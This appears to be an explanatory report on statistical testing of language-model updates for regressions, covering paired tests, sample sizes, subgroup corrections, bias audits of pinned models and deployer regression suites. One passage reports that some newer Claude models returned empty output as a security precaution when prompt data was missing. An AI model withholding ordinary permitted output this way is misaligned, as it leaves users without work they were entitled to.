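A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had really changed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, warns against two common misreadings: treating the p-value as the probability that nothing changed, and concluding from a value above 0.05 that nothing did.

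McNemar's test gives a p-value for a paired comparison. It excludes the 12 messages that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the update made no difference on average, each of the eight disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The eight can go 2^8 = 256 ways, and nine of those include at least seven negative flips. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is therefore p = 2 × 9/256 ≈ 0.07.

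For this example, the calculation is one line of code in the free Python library SciPy, `binomtest(7, 8, 0.5)`. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of Yiddish language models, uses the same function. With fewer than six disagreements, p can't fall below 0.05 even if all of them are negative flips.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of the test, which counts only splits in which the new version does worse. This halves the p-value to 0.035, below the usual threshold. The charity can use the one-sided test if it decides to do so before seeing which way the answers moved. Choosing the direction afterwards would double its rate of false alarms.

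Kübler and colleagues tried the test on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Rerunning an unchanged Llama model, or moving it to other hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers, and the test detected no loss of accuracy. Two versions that used less exact arithmetic flipped 8.7% and 9.0%. In the first, about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but in the second, accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). Because the flip rates were so close, a rule based on them alone would have treated the two versions alike.

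A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the size of the loss, which a p-value doesn't. The interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The usual method assumes that sampling errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For the 20 Somali messages, it gives a loss of between 6 and 54 points, which excludes zero even though p is 0.07. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual method for small test sets and reports that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also do poorly. An exact interval for the share of disagreements that are negative flips runs from 47% to 99.7%, which includes the 50% expected if nothing had changed.

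### Sixty chosen messages

Now suppose the charity tests 60 Somali messages and finds the same rates, with 21 negative flips and three positive ones. The p-value drops to 0.0003. The share of disagreements that are negative flips is still 87.5%, but the exact interval narrows to between 68% and 97%. To get 60 Somali messages by random sampling, the charity would have to test about 3,000 messages.

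If the true rates are 35% negative flips and 5% positive flips, a test on 20 messages has only a 45% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With 60 messages, the chance is 97%.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases a paired comparison needs. If n is the share of negative flips and m the share of positive ones, then for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 0.05 threshold:

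cases needed = 7.85 × (n + m − (n − m)²) / (n − m)²

With 5% positive flips throughout, this gives:

| Loss in Somali accuracy | Negative flips | Somali cases needed | Random messages that would supply them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 points | 35% | 27 | 1,350 |
| 20 points | 25% | 51 | 2,550 |
| 10 points | 15% | 149 | 7,450 |
| 5 points | 10% | 463 | 23,150 |

The formula uses the normal approximation, so it slightly underestimates the number of cases needed when samples are small. The exact test needs about 35 cases to detect a 30-point loss. When the loss is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The charity receives 200 Somali messages a year, so it would need more than two years to collect enough to detect a five-point loss and can realistically test only for large losses.

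Pairing reduces the number of cases needed because many questions are easy for both versions or hard for both. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many cases as a paired one. The reduction is smaller when the versions often disagree. For the charity's 30-point loss, an unpaired test would need 29 messages for each version, only slightly more than the 27 needed for a paired test.

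The charity should also draw the 60 messages at random from all the Somali messages it receives. Using only messages that led to complaints could bias the results. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested a similar kind of selection on conversations that users had rated themselves. They made rejected answers about twice as likely to be sampled as other answers. The estimates of satisfaction were biased, and a larger sample didn't reduce the bias.

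Testing extra Somali messages distorts the overall average unless the charity weights each group by its true share. The charity's update raised its true average from 90% to 90.4%, even though Somali accuracy fell to 60%. If Somali makes up 60 of the 1,000 test cases instead of 20, the unweighted average is 89.1%, which looks like a fall.

Very similar messages add less information than independent ones. If the 60 messages are 12 sets of five near-copies, and results within a set have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent messages under a standard correction. When Kotawala allowed for similarity between questions on the same subject, the test could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, up from four.

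The charity should also decide how many cases to use before it looks at the results. If it finds p = 0.07 and keeps adding messages until p drops below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. In a simulation by Patra and Jha with no real effect, checking the data up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false alarm in 37.6% of studies.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping cases that are unlikely to flip, since they don't affect the test. They ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found that its result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out removed nearly half the work and still caught 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions caused. This approach suits small changes to one model but is risky for a new snapshot. In Ma and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 updates, most regressions were on texts that had received the same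 label in all 20 repeated runs. The charity should therefore keep Somali questions that the old version always answers correctly.

Even if 60 cases produce no negative flips, the true rate could be nearly 5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. To bring this upper limit down to 1%, the charity would need about 300 cases without a flip.

### Testing twenty subgroups at once

The charity may want to check 20 subgroups, such as languages, topics and age groups. If it uses a threshold of 0.05 for each and nothing has changed, it will get about one false alarm per update on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The exact test produces somewhat fewer false alarms in very small subgroups, because only a few p-values are possible there.

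The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The result for the 60 Somali cases is still significant, with a p-value of 0.0003.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real losses. As *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes, the method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

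The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05 / 20, finds the largest k that passes, and flags that subgroup and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose four of the charity's 20 subgroups have p-values below 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
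|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0003 | 0.0025, flagged | 0.0025, flagged | 0.0025, flagged |
| 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00263, flagged | 0.0050, flagged |
| 0.0060 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.0075, flagged |
| 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.0100 |

Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is usually small. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared these corrections in audits of language models, using data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same groups as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the groups it flagged had real effects.

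All these corrections cause the charity to miss more regressions. With the Bonferroni threshold for 20 subgroups, the chance of detecting the 30-point loss with 60 cases falls from 97% to about 77%. The charity would need about 100 cases to keep the chance at 97%.

For the charity, a missed regression is probably worse than a false alarm, which takes only some extra marking to resolve. The charity could therefore use the 0.05 threshold for a first check, then test each flagged subgroup on fresh messages, again at 0.05. The probability that an unchanged subgroup fails both tests is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, the same limit as under Bonferroni, and only flagged subgroups need a second set of cases. If a subgroup has too few messages for two sets, the charity has to choose between the stricter threshold and more false alarms.

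Kübler and colleagues also offer a test for the worst-hit group. It calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each group, where b and c are the numbers of negative and positive flips, and takes the largest value. It then simulates the flips in every group as coin tosses and checks how often the largest simulated value is at least as high. This automatically accounts for the number of groups. If 20 subgroups had eight flips each, at least one would have seven or more negative flips about half the time by chance alone. In simulations, this test was the most sensitive when only one group had got worse, whereas pooling all the cases worked best when the loss was widespread.

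### Measuring a change in the gap between groups

The charity could test whether an update has widened the gap between its Somali and English users, instead of testing Somali alone. Regulators and auditors often care about such gaps. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies how reliably an audit can measure a change in such a gap.

Their audits compare a model that its owner keeps updating with the original version, left unchanged. In each reporting period, both versions classify the same newly labelled cases. The gap is the difference between two groups in the true-positive rate (the share of real cases the model finds), with a separate analysis for false positives. The audit estimates:

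D = average over all periods of (|gap of updated version| − |gap of original version|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, not which group does better. A positive D means that the update widened the gap.

Taking the absolute value of an estimated gap biases it upward. Suppose the true gap is zero, and half of all samples show +2 points and half show −2. The estimates correctly average zero, but their absolute values average 2 points. This bias is small when the true gap is large, because the estimates rarely have the wrong sign.

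In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original version has a rate of 50% in both groups. The updated version has 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true gap widens by 5 points. With 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger, sampling inflates the original version's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated version's by only 0.04. The expected estimate of the widening is therefore 5 + 0.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points. Averaging over ten periods cuts the spread of the estimates by about two-thirds but leaves the bias unchanged.

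Ceross and Zhu then tested how often audits reach the right verdict. They simulated 20 histories of a model updated at fixed intervals, with conditions changing differently for the two groups. They audited each history 100 times, with ten periods and 1,250 cases per period. The verdict was that the gap had shrunk if the whole 95% interval was below −0.5 points, that it had grown if the whole interval was above 0.5 points, and that the change was within the margin if the whole interval was between those values. Otherwise the audit was inconclusive.

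They compared three ways of building the interval. All use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit's own data and recalculates D each time. A percentile interval takes the middle 95% of these values. A basic interval reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 2.0 and the percentile interval runs from 0.2 to 3.4, the basic interval runs from 0.6 to 3.8. The width is the same, but only the basic interval lies wholly above 0.5, so the verdict changes from inconclusive to "grown". The third method is a basic interval built from smaller resamples. These are the results for 2,000 audits of the true-positive rate:

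| Interval | Contains the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from the percentile to the basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts but 14 times as many wrong ones, raising the share of verdicts that were wrong from 3.7% to 10.3%. Of the 43 wrong verdicts with the basic interval, 13 were that the gap had shrunk when it had not. In one of those audits, the gap had grown by 2.1 points but was estimated to have shrunk by 1.9. The percentile interval left that audit inconclusive.

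The percentile interval isn't always better. In the example where the gap widened by 5 points, the bias meant that it contained the true change in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for the basic interval. Using it still led to a correct verdict of an increase in 58% of the audits and never to a wrong verdict. Ceross and Zhu's models were simple statistical classifiers in simulations, so their error rates may not carry over to a language model, but the bias affects any audit that subtracts absolute gaps estimated from samples.

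Even a perfectly measured gap can shrink without any group doing better. If accuracy on English messages falls from 95% to 85% while accuracy on Somali messages stays at 80%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. Ceross and Zhu found a similar pattern when they compared Black and white people in US census data. Updating the model reduced the gap in false-positive rates by 0.69 points on average, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap grew by 0.53 points instead.

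They recommend setting the decision margin before looking at the results and always reporting each group's own change. The charity can avoid the bias by comparing the old and new Somali scores with the paired test, since that comparison involves no absolute gap. It should do the same for English. If it also wants to make a claim about the gap, 60 Somali cases are far too few. Ceross and Zhu's audits each used 12,500 cases, and 96% of the audits were still inconclusive with the percentile interval.

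### Getting more from each label

Marking Somali answers is slow and requires experts, so methods that need fewer labels could help the charity. Chen, Zaharia and Zou worked on an early version of this problem before their study of GPT-4. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text. Between spring 2020 and spring 2021, accuracy changed by more than one point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service on spoken digits fell by 7 points, partly because it more often transcribed "four" as "five".

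Their method, MASA, estimates how often a service confuses each label with each other label. It divides the test data by true label and difficulty, takes two cases from each part, and then keeps drawing from the part where another case should reduce the error most. The ideal number of cases from a part is proportional to its share of the data times its uncertainty, where:

uncertainty = √(1 − sum of the squared shares of each predicted label)

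A few cases are enough for any part of the data where the service always gives the same answer, because the uncertainty there is zero. MASA needed 51% to 94% fewer cases than random sampling for the same precision. On one set of spoken digits, it needed 1,100 cases instead of 18,500. These savings are in calls to the service, since MASA requires data that is already labelled.

This rule would add few Somali test cases. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the uncertainty is 0.69 for Somali messages at 60% accuracy and 0.40 for other messages at 91%. But Somali makes up only 2% of the data, so out of 1,000 cases the rule would assign it about 34, up from 20 with random sampling. The rule minimises the total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. The charity would have to give Somali extra weight or set a minimum of 60 Somali cases.

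Newer methods need fewer human labels because they combine them with an AI model's judgements. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge marks every answer and a person marks a random sample of them. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 200 Somali answers. A Somali speaker marks 40 of these and passes 65%, while the judge passed 82.5% of the same 40. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 17.5 points too high, so the estimate for all 200 is 80 − 17.5 = 62.5%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the 40 human marks alone if the judge's marks agree closely enough with the person's.

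*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) describes a way to choose which cases the person marks. Cases the AI model is unsure about get a higher chance of selection. To keep the estimate fair, the method weights each correction by the inverse of that chance, so a correction to a case with a one-in-four chance counts four times. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays to compare how often patients over and under 40 had an enlarged heart. Random labelling needed nearly three times as many labels to be about as precise as their method.

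With very few labels, it is hard to learn even how an AI judge's marks relate to a person's. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) learn this relationship from related tasks. To see whether chatbots answered election questions differently when told the user's race or party, they had people rate 40 pairs of answers for each of 72 comparisons. They corrected the judge's scores for each comparison using the human ratings from the other comparisons, which gave narrower intervals. In a trial with known answers, though, intervals from the smallest samples missed the true value too often. The charity could use its English marks to correct an AI judge, but this won't help much if the judge makes different mistakes in Somali.

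A related approach improves a small group's estimate by pulling it towards a prediction based on the other groups. Kawano and colleagues apply this to prediction-powered estimates. On a benchmark with 34 kinds of task and about 27 labels for each, it cut the typical error from 8.2 points to 5.9. On user-rated conversations, it halved the width of the intervals for the smallest groups. Most of the improvement on the benchmark came from extra information, such as how difficult each question had been for earlier models, and little came from pooling alone.

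For detecting a regression in one small group, such pooling can be dangerous. The weight on the group's own result is:

weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance of the group's result)

Suppose accuracy averages 90% across the charity's subgroups, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If accuracy on 20 Somali messages is 60%, the sampling variance is 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.012, so the Somali result gets a weight of 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.012), or 17%. The pooled estimate for Somali is then 0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 90% = 85%, which hides most of the 30-point loss. An AI judge that also marked the Somali answers down would bring the estimate closer to the truth, but only if it can recognise bad advice in Somali.

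## One pinned model audited again after a year

In 2023, OpenAI said it would not change a pinned model in ways that affect its output. Facchini sent identical requests to one of OpenAI's pinned models in September 2025 and again in September 2026, and the answers followed a different pattern the second time. The requests tested for bias, meaning that a model treats people differently because of their name or background. New York City requires employers who use AI hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. If the provider changes the model within that year, the employer is relying on an audit of a system it no longer uses.

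### One pitch and 216 founders

In each request, the model played an experienced venture capitalist evaluating a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool. It replied with a decision on whether to invest and, if so, an amount in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between requests.

Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male from each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and with a less famous one from each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), which made 216 founders. Facchini sent each one 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls. The whole project, with ten models and three dates, took 248,400 calls.

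Facchini divides each difference in the average amount by the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` offered founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so the elite premium was 0.47 standard deviations.

### What changed in the second run

The model invested every time in both years, so only the amounts could differ. The table compares other names with White American names, and other universities with American ones. The p-values are for the change from 2025 to 2026, after Holm's correction for nine tests.

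| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p, counting calls | p, counting names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | < 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.094 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.247 | 1.000 |
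| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.294 | 1.000 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

When names are the units, a joint test of all nine effects finds that the pattern changed (p = 0.005), but no single effect is significant after Holm's correction. These results are compatible because the joint test combines several modest changes, while Holm's method requires a p-value below 0.0056 for the strongest single effect. That effect, for French names, had an uncorrected p-value of 0.015. The joint result also calls for some caution, because its formula tends to give slightly too many false positives with only 36 names, and Facchini used a more careful simulation only for the single effects.

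The premiums for all five groups of names fell. Each premium is measured against the same six White American names, so if the model's outputs became more favorable to those six, all five premiums would fall together. The nine changes are therefore not all independent findings.

The fall in the elite premium also came almost entirely from one country, the United States. The gap between Harvard and Utah shrank from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while the gap between Oxford and Sussex stayed near 17,000 and the gap between Tsinghua and Harbin near 4,700. Facchini made this breakdown only after seeing the data, so the finding still needs to be confirmed.

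### Why 5,400 calls are not 5,400 observations

Four of the nine changes are significant if every call counts as an independent observation, but none are if each name counts as one observation. Each name appears in 150 calls, enough to measure very precisely how the model treats a particular name such as Jean Martin. However, the model may respond to something about that name that other French names don't share. For a claim about French names in general, the sample is six names, compared with six White American ones.

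Facchini measured how much the names differ. In 2025, the average amounts for names of the same group and gender had a standard deviation of 4,643 euros. Random variation between calls would produce only 2,677. Variances add up, so the part that comes from the names themselves is:

√(4,643² − 2,677²) ≈ 3,800 euros

More calls would reduce the 2,677 but not the 3,800. The difference between six French and six White American names has a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of about 2,700 euros. Unlimited calls would lower it only to about 2,200, while using 60 names in each group, with the same number of calls per name, would lower it to about 850.

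The right unit depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know only how the model treats these 36 names can count calls, but a regulator presumably cares about other founders too and should count names. The elite premium is better supported than the premiums for groups of names, because every name appears with all six universities and so serves as its own comparison.

Counting names also makes changes harder to detect. Before correction, a change in the elite premium would have to be at least 0.18 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and a change for a group of names would have to be at least 0.26 to 0.35, depending on the group. The elite premium fell by only 0.10, so the lack of a significant result is poor evidence that it stayed the same.

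The same problem arises whenever a tester repeats questions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating a model's repeated answers as if they came from independent participants. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the limited benefit of rerunning the same questions. Suppose the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

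The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for similarity within each group of related results. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors from a table of individual results.

### How much a model varies without an update

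Facchini ran the snapshot again on 18 October 2026, five weeks after the second run, to measure the ordinary variation between runs. The elite premium was 0.38, compared with 0.37 in September. The change over the year was about ten times the change over five weeks.

That ratio exaggerates the change, because the repeat happened to give a very similar result. Judging by the margin of error, two runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.03, so the year's change was three or four times the ordinary variation. For female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the effects moved less than twice as far in a year as in five weeks, so the table gives no evidence of a real change.

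Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show that without a baseline for same-day variation, a model's ordinary variation can be mistaken for a change over time. They had a pinned Qwen model rank ten solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems, then sent 100 identical requests the next day. Only 78 of the rankings matched, which looked like an overnight change. But when they later repeated the requests several times a day, 80.5% of rankings matched within a day and 80.0% between days, so the model had been varying all along. They also tested the snapshot that Facchini audited, and 85% of its rankings matched whether the repeats were hours or a day apart.

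A single repeat audit can also fall at a time when scores are unusually high or low. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a pinned GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score showed no overall trend, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles explained about 20% of the variation between time points and spanned 14% of the scoring scale. The study used only one problem, so the swings may be smaller or larger on other tasks.

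Facchini's first run was on a Sunday and the second on a Monday. The October repeat was also on a Sunday, but its elite premium matched the Monday run's, so a simple difference between Sundays and Mondays can't explain the drop over the year. The time of day might still have mattered.

Some variation is abrupt. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chat applications on 29 days. On six of those days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff than usual, wrote comments that were 16% longer, and rated proposed reforms lower. The provider had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name. Two days picked at random would have had a 34% chance of including exactly one of these six. Several repeats, on different days and at different hours, therefore make a much better baseline than one.

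The baseline also has to come from the same model. Facchini repeated the audit on four other models after five weeks, with the same names and settings. The elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remained significant after correction even with names as the units of analysis. The premium of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, though within its September run alone it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. A fall of 0.10 stands out for GPT-4.1 only because that model is otherwise fairly steady.

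### An unknown cause

Facchini's software saved every prompt, and the prompts are identical in both years, so a change in wording can't explain the result. But in 2025 the software didn't save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that the first run used this snapshot is the program that sent the requests.

Even with that record, the cause would be uncertain. OpenAI might have changed its servers, filters or default settings, or replaced the model. Facchini claims only that the same model name returned different results, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

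Facchini suggests that future audits save the server's fingerprint with every answer, but this may not be enough. OpenAI's endpoint returned 19 different fingerprints during one day of Zhu and Zhang's tests. The fingerprints did not help predict whether two answers would agree, since pairs of rankings with the same fingerprint matched 85.4% of the time and pairs with different fingerprints matched 88.4% of the time.

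### The bias outlasts the model

Facchini's second study compared four older models with the successors their providers offered in September 2026. These are the elite premiums, with a refusal to invest counted as zero euros:

| Older and newer model | Standard deviations | Euros |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
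| DeepSeek-V3.1 → V4-Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two columns often show changes in opposite directions. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but shrank in euros, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. An auditor who picked one measure after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a deterioration.

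In all four pairs, the nine effects, tested jointly, differed between the two models. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction. Facchini measured both models on the same day only for the OpenAI pair. In the other three pairs, the measurements were a year apart, so the difference could partly come from changes the provider made to the service in that time.

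DeepSeek's premium also took a different form. The older model funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 56% of the others, while the newer one funded about 91% and 57%. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. Auditing only the amounts paid out would have shown the bias shrinking by two-thirds, when it had mostly moved into the decision to invest.

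The charity could miss a regression in the same way. If a new version refused more of the Somali messages but gave equally good advice on the rest, the charity would find nothing wrong by checking only the answers.

Founders from elite universities nevertheless had an advantage in all sixteen runs on the language-learning pitch, across ten models from five providers, with premiums between 0.17 and 0.88. In a third study, Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, including a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for children's clothes. The premium was positive and significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Within each of the other five models, the premium varied across pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. Some of that variation may come from the time of the run, because every model received the pitches in the same order.

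Facchini concludes that a bias can be shared by a whole class of models, while the evidence for it is specific to one model on one date. The first half of this theory is less secure than the count of sixteen out of sixteen suggests. Facchini acknowledges forming it after seeing the results from the first two dates. Facchini fixed the direction in advance only for the third study and later changed parts of that analysis, although the original plan gives nearly the same count.

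The direction of a bias can also reverse. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with typically white names for an interview 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. GPT-4o mini favoured typically Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4 mini had no detectable preference. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. The evidence for a reversal includes only one older model, but it shows that an auditor can't assume a successor will be biased in the same direction.

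### Stereotypes from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) tracked bias across more generations of one provider's models. They asked each of twelve models to invent 10,000 user profiles, 20 at a time. They then measured how strongly each of four features (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) was linked to each of four others (social class, education, occupation and main interest), which gave 16 scores per model.

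The measure is Cramér's V, which is 0 if two features are unrelated and 1 if they are linked as closely as possible:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here n is the number of profiles, and m is one less than the number of categories in whichever feature has fewer. χ² adds up, over every combination of categories, the squared difference between the actual and expected counts divided by the expected count. Suppose a model generates profiles of 100 men and 100 women, all engineers or nurses. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women are engineers, each of the four counts differs by 10 from the expected 50. χ² is then 4 × 10² / 50 = 8, and V is √(8 / (200 × 1)) = 0.2. Cao and colleagues rescaled the results so that scores above 1 count as very high for any number of categories.

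| Model | Average of 16 scores | Ethnicity and occupation | Gender and social class | Women among nurses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.40 | 86% |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point. Someone who had measured only the first three models might have expected the decline to continue. The average also doesn't show that some results moved in the opposite direction. GPT-4o had the lowest average of the five but made nearly every nurse a woman, while GPT-5 had the highest average and the most male nurses.

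The scores also have weaknesses. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so a model that completely reversed a stereotype would score the same as before. The 10,000 profiles came from roughly 500 replies, and profiles in the same reply are not independent because the prompt asked for 20 diverse people. Cao and colleagues found similar scores for the newest models with 5,000 to 20,000 profiles, but they didn't report this check for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They also had to merge each model's descriptions into common categories, which reduced GPT-5's 1,128 descriptions of ethnicity and GPT-3.5's 42 to six groups. Some of the rise may come from this merging.

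An instruction to avoid stereotypes did not significantly improve any of the 16 scores. A deployer that found such a bias after an update couldn't rely on a system prompt instruction to remove it.

### Unequal treatment and wrong answers

None of these audits measures whether a model's answers are right. There is no correct amount to invest in a language-learning app, and Facchini doesn't claim that a premium for elite universities is unfair. Many people would welcome the premium's fall from 0.47 to 0.37. Whether the change counts as a behavioural regression depends on what the fund using the model wanted from it.

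Such tests also take little work because they don't need a right answer to compare against. The charity could send the same English message about rent arrears under many Somali and many English names, then compare how often the answers mention the right to appeal. It wouldn't need a Somali speaker to mark them. But because all the messages would be in English, the test couldn't detect a fall in the quality of answers written in Somali.

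## A regression suite for a deployer with little capacity

The charity needs a regression suite that it can rerun at every change to learn whether advice in Somali has become worse. Few deployers seem to have one. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes in which developers moved their software off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Developers made an estimated 82% of these moves after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of their notes on the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though some developers may have tested without writing it down.

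### Requirements, grouped tests and a gate

Chishti and colleagues propose a method that a deployer can use without the provider's help. The deployer first writes a production contract, which sets rules for the model's behavior and a threshold for each. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format its output correctly every time and commit no security violations.

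They tested the method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases mostly stayed stable. Most failures involved JSON, a strict text format that other programs read. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that processed lists of items. When a prompt lacked some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the output anyway, while three newer models returned it empty as a security precaution. Whether that is a regression depends on the contract; the charity, for example, would probably prefer no deadline to an invented one.

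The trial shows that a small team can write such tests and find specific faults with them. The paper gives no failure rates by group or model, so it doesn't establish how often updates cause these faults. Chishti and colleagues conclude that group scores reveal losses that an overall score hides, but they report no overall score for comparison. Some of their comparisons are between small and large models, not between a model and its successor. They also collected the answers by hand from Claude's web application, which doesn't show exact version identifiers.

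For the charity, a contract could look like this:

| Rule | Check | The gate blocks the update if |
|---|---|---|
| The charity's software can read the answer | Format check | Any answer fails |
| The answer is in the language of the message | Language-detection software | More than 2% of a subgroup's answers fail |
| Any deadline in the answer is correct | An adviser's checklist | A deadline the old version got right is wrong in two of three runs |
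| The answer contains the facts the client needs | An adviser's checklist | The paired test finds a loss in any subgroup |

Only the most dangerous errors should block an update on their own, since almost every update loses some correct answers.

### Preparing the cases

The charity should pin a snapshot and keep the model's name in one settings file. In 94% of the moves Kim studied, developers had to edit program code, and in 26% they had to change the name in three or more files. For each answer, the software should save the time, the requested and returned model names, the API version, the settings and the system prompt version.

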